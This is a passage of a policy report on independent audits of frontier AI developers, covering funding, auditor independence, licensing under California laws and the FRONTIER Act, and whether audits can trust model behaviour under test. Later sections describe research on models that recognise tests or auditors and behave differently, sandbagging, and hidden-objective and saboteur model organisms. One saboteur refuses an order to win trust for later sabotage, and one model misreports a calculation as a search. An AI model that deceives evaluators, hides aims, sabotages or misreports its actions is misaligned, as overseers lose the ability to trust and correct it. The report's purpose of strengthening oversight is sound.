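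A central fund need not be expensive. Two AAL-2 audits a year at each of the six companies in the accord would cost $12 million, assuming about $1 million per audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The money could come from a levy on the industry, from insurers or from large business customers. Insurers have reason to want accurate reports because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that would never pay out more than $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $1 trillion. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

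The most direct way to deal with the developer's power to choose its auditor would be to have a regulator assign one. But if the regulator chose a new auditor for every model, vetting and training it could take longer than the gap between releases. A better plan would be to assign an auditor for two or three years and require the developer to keep giving it access. The auditor would then have time to learn the company's systems, and the developer could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

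Governments could also do the audits themselves. The UK has built a substantial team at its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But public auditors depend on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the department. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might prefer a mild report on one of them, or a severe report on a company it dislikes. Legal protection against dismissal and a duty to publish would help, but both would take time to arrange.

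The strongest arrangement for the leading developers would combine assignment of auditors by a regulator, payment from a levy and random rechecks of the auditors' factual work. A similar arrangement worked in Gujarat. Until such a system is in place, disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest improvement, although it helps readers allow for the conflicts without removing them.

### The accord has no test of independence

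Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a critical gap because it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her firm would benefit from rules that favoured accredited auditors over non-profits such as METR, which is a reason for caution about her support for accreditation. Her main criticism holds regardless of that interest, because the accord's one page doesn't define independence.

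OpenAI's programme shows how much the accord lets companies decide. OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors and presents their work as meeting its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. The four include Goodfire, with its investment from Anthropic and its research for OpenAI's own staff. The accord allows all of this, and would have allowed OpenAI to pick four weak assessors, though some of those it chose may turn out to be tough critics.

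The companies could fix part of this before the 31 December deadline without waiting for a regulator. When a company announces its auditor, it could publish who chose and paid the firm, what else the firm sells to it, which members of the audit team have worked for an AI developer or discussed a job with one in the past four years, and who may change or block the report.

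## Who is qualified to audit, and who checks the auditors?

An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still miss a serious fault through lack of skill. As of early December 2026, no American law in force specifies what skills an auditor of frontier AI must have, and no public body inspects such auditors' work. California has passed two laws that will begin to set requirements, and the FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing IVOs. But financial auditing suggests that a licence is not enough, because inspectors regularly find serious faults in the work of licensed accountants.

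### The skills an audit needs

Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's management, controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

| Skill | What it contributes | What an audit could miss without it |
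|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Tests that draw out what a model can really do | A dangerous ability that a weak test failed to reveal |
| Machine-learning engineering | A close reading of training code, logs and settings | A training task that rewards cheating |
| Security | Attempts to break into systems and steal weights | A way out of a test environment |
| Biology, chemistry or other risk expertise | A judgement on whether an answer would help make a weapon | A short hint that solves the hardest step |
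| Assurance | Samples of records, tests of controls, and a way to weigh conflicting evidence | A rule that staff ignore |

Technical people can underrate the last skill. A skilled hacker might find three ways into a developer's network without asking whether anyone at the company noticed the break-ins. An experienced accountant might establish that the right manager approved every biological test, but not notice that the tests were too easy. Rowan's audit needed both kinds of people. Drawing 300 flagged cases at random is ordinary assurance work, but planting realistic imitations of dangerous behaviour takes someone who knows how AI agents go wrong.

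### Must the team mirror the developer's?

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. He argues that the team cannot audit a role it lacks.

METR found misclassified agent traffic at Anthropic, which offers some support for this, since a team of biologists and accountants would probably not have known where to look.

Chiodo's claim is too strong as a general rule, though. An auditor can find out whether Rowan's staff reviewed flagged cases within a day without being able to build the monitoring system. The rule works better when the auditor has to judge whether something is good enough. For example, only someone who could design a sound test of a model's virology skills can say whether the developer's test was sound. An IVO judging whether a developer's protection is adequate would therefore need expertise that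 more closely matches the work it audits than an auditor checking whether the developer followed its own framework would.

Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, would form "dream teams" from an existing audit firm, a company that tests clients' security by trying to break in, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. California's AB 1405 similarly requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills "collectively".

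The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors for parts of an assessment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the lead IVO would remain fully responsible for the report, and subcontractors would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. One small group of biologists could then work for several IVOs.

Specialists can miss a problem that spans their fields. Suppose a biologist finds that a model gives useful help with growing a virus, and a security expert finds that the model's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. Both findings could be right, yet the filter might miss exactly the requests that worried the biologist. The lead auditor has to know enough to ask whether it does. And if several audits share the same biologists, a danger they overlook would be missing from every report they worked on.

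A lead auditor with specialists is more practical than a team that duplicates the developer's whole staff. Before work starts, the lead should match each claim in the audit's scope to someone who can test it. The report should list any claims that nobody on the team could test.

### What each credential proves

An auditor can hold several kinds of credential, and they differ in how much anyone has checked.

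| Credential | Who grants it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Usually a government agency | The auditor filed the required information | Whether the auditor is any good |
| Certification | An independent body | A person, product or system met a published standard | Anything outside that standard |
| Accreditation | A body that assesses assessors | The organisation is competent to do a stated kind of work | Whether it did a particular audit well |
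| Licence | A government | The auditor met the legal conditions for doing the work | Whether those conditions were strict enough |

All four depend on an underlying standard. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with a defined set of expectations to audit against. An accreditor can check that an auditor keeps careful records and manages conflicts of interest, but without an agreed method for finding hidden aims in a model, it cannot check that the auditor looks for them correctly.

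AIUC-1, one of the standards already in use, comes from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer. Desai describes a new service that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination by accountants of a company's security and related controls. The combination adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

This could help a bank decide whether to trust an agent with its customers' data. It covers frontier risks only partly, because it applies to agents that businesses use. A certificate for a released agent would not cover a model that only the developer's employees use. The accountants' examination might cover some of the developer's security, but it was not designed to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

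### What California and Virginia have enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 because neither has an urgency clause, and their main requirements apply later.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain its own methods, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that take account of problems such as false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO would report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

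The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. An early version would have given developers a strong reason to, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless shown otherwise. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Developers therefore have less to gain from an audit, but a lenient auditor can do less harm to injured people's lawsuits.

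Working groups will help the agency write the standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers might later face audits under these standards, so the agency should treat their advice on strictness with some caution.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what an auditor must file, including its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before registering it, and must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

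The registry still places some limits on auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. They may not judge systems they helped build, and they may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. In a covered audit, that last rule would forbid job talks like those between Anthropic and one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment.

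METR's assessment might not have counted as a covered audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires should qualify, but testing whether a model can break into a network probably would not. Transparency Coalition overstates the law's scope by describing it as a ban on all AI audits by unregistered firms.

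The law treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors, deeming them to meet its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. Those standards require competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about AI should refuse the work or find help. But the board is unlikely to know whether an audit of a model's training was competent, and would need technical advisers to investigate a complaint about one.

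Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 would originally have created a licence for independent verification organisations (IVOs), but legislators reduced it to a study, according to VPAP's *Va. Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists the bill as taking effect on 1 July 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether an IVO system is feasible and, if it recommends one, whether the state could license the auditors. The legislature set aside $25,000 for the study. Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

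### The licence in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's licence would be much more demanding than California's registration. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to

- show that it is independent of the AI industry, and report its funding and revenue,
- explain which tests, measures and methods it would use,
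- explain how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them,
- list the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and
- explain how it would keep its methods up to date.

Panels of experts on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. The auditor who does the separate compliance audit would not need a licence but would need "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety.

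Requiring a plan is sensible because it gives the government something specific to judge. A well-known applicant could not rely on its reputation if its plan for testing biological risk was a list of multiple-choice questions. But the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses carry an acceptable risk. No assessor can ensure this, since a developer may ignore its advice. Unless the rules define the phrase loosely, no applicant could honestly qualify.

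The duty to keep methods current could also conflict with the duty to follow the plan. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. An IVO that discovers models can now recognise its main test should replace the test immediately. The rules should therefore let an IVO change its methods first and explain the change to the Under Secretary within a few days.

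### Losing the licence when a model fails

The harshest condition requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out not to have an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO keeps its licence only if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's failure to make them was to blame, with no fault in its own work.

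A severe penalty is easier to justify because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over a death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost a business to an AI cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all. Losing its licence would therefore be the main risk a careless IVO faced.

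But the condition would also punish careful IVOs. Suppose an IVO uses the best tests available, and a year later researchers invent a better one that reveals a hidden danger in a model the IVO approved. The exception does not apply because the IVO did not identify the danger, and the bill offers no defence for competent work.

The risk also grows with the number of clients. Suppose for each client there is a 2% chance each year that an approved model turns out to have a danger the IVO missed. An IVO with one client has about a 10% chance of losing its licence over five years. With four clients, the chance is about 33%, even if the IVO is equally careful with each. If it loses the licence, all four clients need a new assessor at once.

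An IVO could protect itself by warning about everything and recommending every possible correction. This would make its reports less useful, because the developer and the government could not tell the serious warnings from the defensive ones. Worse, an IVO that discovered its own mistake might hesitate to admit it, because under a literal reading of the bill it could lose its licence even if it reported the mistake promptly and the developer fixed it the next day.

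Nobody has held such a licence, so there is no direct evidence about how auditors would respond. The rule would probably make IVOs more careful about obvious faults, but it could drive away the organisations with the most to lose. An accounting firm might decide that the work was not worth the risk to its reputation, while a new company with one client and few other prospects might accept that risk.

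Congress could keep most of the deterrent by requiring that licences be revoked for careless or dishonest work, but not when an IVO followed a sound, current plan and reported its mistakes promptly. For lesser faults, the Under Secretary could order closer supervision or stop an IVO from assessing one kind of risk. California's law is closer to this, since its listed grounds for suspension concern the auditor's conduct and do not include a model's failure.

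### Inspecting auditors' work

A regulator should be able to identify careless auditors before a model fails. In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects auditors' work every year. A similar body for AI could register auditors, inspect a selection of their audits, publish the results and discipline those who did poor work.

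The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a smaller number at random. They read parts of the audit file to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) found too little evidence in eight of 64 audits.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with this fault at the six largest firms.

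| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The licensed accountants at these firms follow detailed standards, yet at two of the firms a third of the inspected audits lacked enough evidence in 2025. Smaller, specialised audits can be worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the inspected audits of brokerage firms that year.

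An audit opinion can be right even if the auditor did too little work to support it, so the figures do not mean that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. Inspectors found eight faulty KPMG audits, all from the risky group, and none among the 12 they chose at random. With so small a random sample, though, the true rate among ordinary audits could still be as high as about 22%.

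The combined rate at the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, fell from 20% to 8% in one year, which has started an argument about the PCAOB's inspections. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) casts doubt on the results, putting the odds of such a fall by chance at one in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings before publication, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some findings were removed after a challenge.

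This is speculation, by the post's own account. The calculation rules out chance only if the inspected audits are similar from year to year, and the PCAOB warns that the mix changes. It still faulted a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, so it had not become lenient with every firm, though the suspicion is about favours to the largest ones. Better auditing probably explains some of the improvement, because deficiency rates were already falling. Outsiders cannot tell how much, since the law keeps the draft findings secret.

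An inspector of AI auditors should therefore publish how many draft findings it withdrew and why, even if it has to keep the details secret. It would also need funding that the White House could not easily cut.

Inspection would catch only some of the errors in AI audits. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's records but not the client's books, which is often why they cannot say whether the accounts were wrong. An AI inspector with the same access could discover that an auditor had opened 30 files but reported opening 300, but would not discover a model that the developer had hidden from the auditor. Until there are detailed standards for AI audits, the inspector could mainly check whether auditors followed their own plans.

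The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary some of the powers needed to check IVOs. IVOs would have to keep their evidence for at least five years and show it to the Under Secretary on request, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. But the bill sets no schedule for inspecting IVOs and does not require anyone to publish inspection results. Because there are only a few very large developers to cover, an inspector could review at least part of every IVO's work each year.

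### Too few people

Auditors, inspectors and developers would all compete for the same people. Few specialists in frontier AI evaluation also know how to test a company's controls. Kahn reports that AI companies often use lucrative offers to lure away people who have both skills.

Brundage expects both start-ups and established accounting and testing firms to enter the business. His own institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards but does not intend to do audits. It had raised $7.5 million by January towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if auditors adopted its standard.

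Assembling teams with mixed skills would increase the supply of qualified auditors faster than training each person in every skill. An accountant can learn enough about AI to manage an audit without learning to train a model. Experts on weapons or on hidden aims in models are harder to replace, and a safety non-profit that lends its best evaluator to an audit firm loses that person's time.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs have licences, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law. These reports would be useful, but the bill's timetable could create a shortage of IVOs before Congress had time to act on them. Every developer already large enough to need an IVO would have one year to hire one, starting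 when the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If that IVO could serve only one developer and no others had qualified by the deadline, the remaining developers would face daily fines even though no IVO could take them on. The Under Secretary would then be under pressure to license weaker applicants. Congress could avoid this by starting the deadline only when licensed IVOs have enough capacity for every developer that needs one.

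## Can auditors trust how a model behaves under test?

Even a skilled, independent auditor sees a model mostly under test and has to infer how it behaves in use. That inference is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Many frontier models can tell tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks, though nobody has measured how much weaker for the newest models.

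The problem mainly affects findings about the model rather than the company. Rowan's 600,000 log entries would be missing whether or not a model recognised the audit. AAL-4 aims to withstand deception by the company, but even an honest company can pass on a misleading result if its model recognised the test.

### How test awareness distorts results

A model has test awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, or recognises who is testing it. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.5%, and more tests of the same kind will only make the auditor more confident in that wrong figure. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing there is real. Anthropic therefore advises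 asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models read records of both kinds and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose. Given one test and one real exchange at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better still.

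A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that when models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments, some of them Anthropic's, in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. Both findings could be right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

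Evaluators have sometimes decided that their results were not worth reporting. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail or murder, because the model often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to assess another frontier model's alignment for much the same reason. Models might also hide abilities by underperforming on purpose, and the AI Security Institute has studied ten methods of detecting this.

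### When the model recognises the user

*User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, studies one kind of test awareness. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can show the model a user's email address. They also put the user's name in a folder title and added a note about the user's job.

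The 280 identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and stated its confidence that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions and answered requests that might be harmful. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded other answers.

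The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence in acting was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with the general public, its estimated chance of solving a question was 1.5 points lower, and grades were lower by 0.11 out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups. The three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but few audit conclusions would depend on them.

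Some individuals had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in acting fell by 5 points, and Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was suspicious of them 14 points more often. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten people with the largest overall effects.

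Safety researchers are also the people most likely to audit a model. An auditor who logs in under a well-known name may see slightly unusual behaviour, and could check for this by repeating some tests under an ordinary name. Clear criteria may help too, since three of four detailed marking guides closed the gap in grades.

Other models besides Claude are affected. The team compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, this time stating the user's name in the instructions. Confidence in acting fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically clear in 16. When the team ran all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again dominated the top ten, but Askell came only 45th. Auditors therefore can't solve the problem by avoiding a short list of names.

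The study mostly measured what models say they would do, not what they do in critical tasks. Its averages also probably overstate the effect on tasks in general, because the team expanded only the tasks on which a pilot had found an effect and dropped several on which it had not. Still, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found a similar problem in standard tests of political bias, which partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit whoever they infer is auditing them.

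In the comparison of 24 models, the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned who the user was in under 3% of their reasoning traces, although their answers still shifted. This is more worrying than the averages. GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

The study does not establish why the mentions faded. One clue is that the change in Claude's confidence broadly persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off, so the user's identity can affect an answer without any written reasoning. An auditor who searches the traces for signs of recognition will find fewer in newer models and could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

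### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then trained it to hide what it was doing.

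Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not.

Several kinds of evidence revealed the objective. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret, and found patterns linked to the objective even during innocent requests. They also had the model write the user's next message. It had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. When Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task, tools for reading internal activity and searching the training data were key to finding the objective, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

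The exercise supports giving auditors deep access, but it was small. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had put documents about the biases into it. If a harmful aim arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

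It is also an old result for this field, and later work complicates its lesson. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the puzzle with a freely available model. This time, neither questioning the model nor making it write the user's message revealed the objective. The researchers did find an internal pattern that became active when the model exploited a bias, but they were unsure whether it would have led a team to the answer.

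*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, which required no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some models but not others, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

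Access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee a better audit. But the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. Skilled people might do better with the same tools. The comparison also did not include searching the training data, which had worked so well in 2025.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. One researcher, working with an automated tool, classified all five correctly within two hours. The tool alone exposed only one saboteur, because its summary of thousands of test records left out the clearest evidence.

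In one of those records, a saboteur refused an improper order to release an AI model. Its reasoning shows it considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing might earn it the trust to do more sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their aims, so the audit's success does not settle METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

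### Sampling real use

| Remedy | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling real use | Behaviour when the model has little reason to suspect a test | Rare failures, and anything that has not happened yet |
| More realistic tests | Likely behaviour before release | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Internal activity | Signs of recognition that the model does not mention | Signals that today's tools misread |
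| Training records | Whether bad behaviour faded just as the model began to recognise tests | Whether the model also improved in real use |

Chiodo told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are looking. An auditor could randomly sample customers' conversations, or tasks from the logs of agents inside the company. Steinhardt objected that having people review random samples "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

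Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even a perfect sample of a released model comes too late to prevent the first case. But Chiodo's proposal checks whether a test predicted real behaviour, which the test alone cannot do. Auditors need both tests and samples of real use, and a method that OpenAI described in June 2026 partly combines them.

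OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on real requests before releasing it. It takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated exchanges as tests, compared with 5.4% of real exchanges and nearly 100% of traditional test questions.

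OpenAI also checked its forecasts against what happened after release. The typical estimate of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. In a retrospective trial, the method exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which had used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This partly answers Steinhardt, because old conversations can reveal a new model's faults before release. However, they are much less likely to reveal faults that appear only when people try new things with a more capable model. OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

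Outsiders usually lack these conversations because they are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with public chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average, so an estimated rate of 30 in 100,000 might be 10 or 90. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, which old chats barely cover. An embedded assessor could avoid much of this problem by choosing the sample and running the simulation on the developer's machines.

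### Looking inside the model and its training

Emergencies, such as an agent discovering that its operators plan to shut it down, are hard to test realistically because they seldom occur in real use. For these scenarios, an auditor can examine the model's internal activity to estimate which ones it recognised as tests. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the digest *Evaluation Awareness*, the model internally recognised that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Recognition appeared only internally in 6.5% of individual turns, and the model mentioned it in 1.1%.

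Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. Whether that is right depends on which tests the model recognised. If they were mostly the extreme scenarios, the remaining 71% would provide little evidence about the behaviour that matters most.

An auditor could count only the tests that the model apparently did not recognise as tests. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If it recognised 950 of them, counting only the other 50 raises the bound to about 6%, and that bound applies only to situations like those 50. The calculation also assumes that the tools can reliably detect when a model recognises a test, which nobody has established.

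Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model. An auditor of a new model would not know whether the adjustment had removed all of the model's recognition of the test or had disturbed something else.

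A model cannot change its training records by behaving well during an audit. Spoken test awareness rose during the training of OpenAI's o3 and also of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it went from 20% to 80%, according to Li and colleagues. With the saved snapshots, an auditor could run the same test on versions from before and after such a rise. If bad behaviour disappeared just as the model began to recognise the test, the auditor should suspect that the model had learned to behave well for evaluators. The same training might also have made the model better behaved everywhere, so the auditor would then need to compare the two versions on realistic conversations that neither recognised as a test.

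## How can audits keep pace with new models?

An audit takes weeks or months, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model every seven to twelve weeks. An auditor who starts on release day may therefore finish just as the company replaces the model. Hiring more auditors would help, but even a large team needs time to run tests and question staff. Auditors can save more time by starting before the release and repeating only the work that changes to the model could affect.

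### How often the leading models change

The OpenAI dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and the Anthropic dates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The date of Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The other two Google dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notices, and partnerawesome's *AI Model Tracker* (2026), a hobby site.

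| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | |
| | GPT-5.5 | 24 April | 50 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 76 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (by invitation) | 7 April | |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
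| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 89 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 175 |

OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, in November. Google's intervals are harder to interpret because Flash models belong to a faster, cheaper line than Pro models, and because Google also released models numbered 3.6 and 3.8 between the models in the last two rows.

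The table leaves out most of the models released. Anthropic released 11 between 7 April and 9 November, about one every three weeks, counting each Fable and Mythos pair once. Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November. Someone has to check even the smaller models, though they may well be less dangerous.

Outside assessments often last as long as the gaps between model releases. METR's March review at Anthropic took one person three weeks, and its later assessment of the company's progress took eleven weeks. OpenAI has agreed to a six-week project with Transluce and a four-month project with Apollo Research. None of these projects is a full audit of a single model. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release but wanted more time.

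Findings also arrive late. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in May, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The AI Security Institute published its network test of GPT-6 Astra 89 days after OpenAI released the model. Late findings are still useful while people use the model they cover.

### What changes between releases

A model can also change while keeping its name. In OpenAI's service for programmers, the name "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI used that name for five versions between May and October. An auditor who tested "chat-latest" on 1 October would have described a model that OpenAI replaced six days later.

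Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot. A business that chose 2.5 Pro because of a good audit now gets its answers from 3.8 Flash, even if it has changed nothing.

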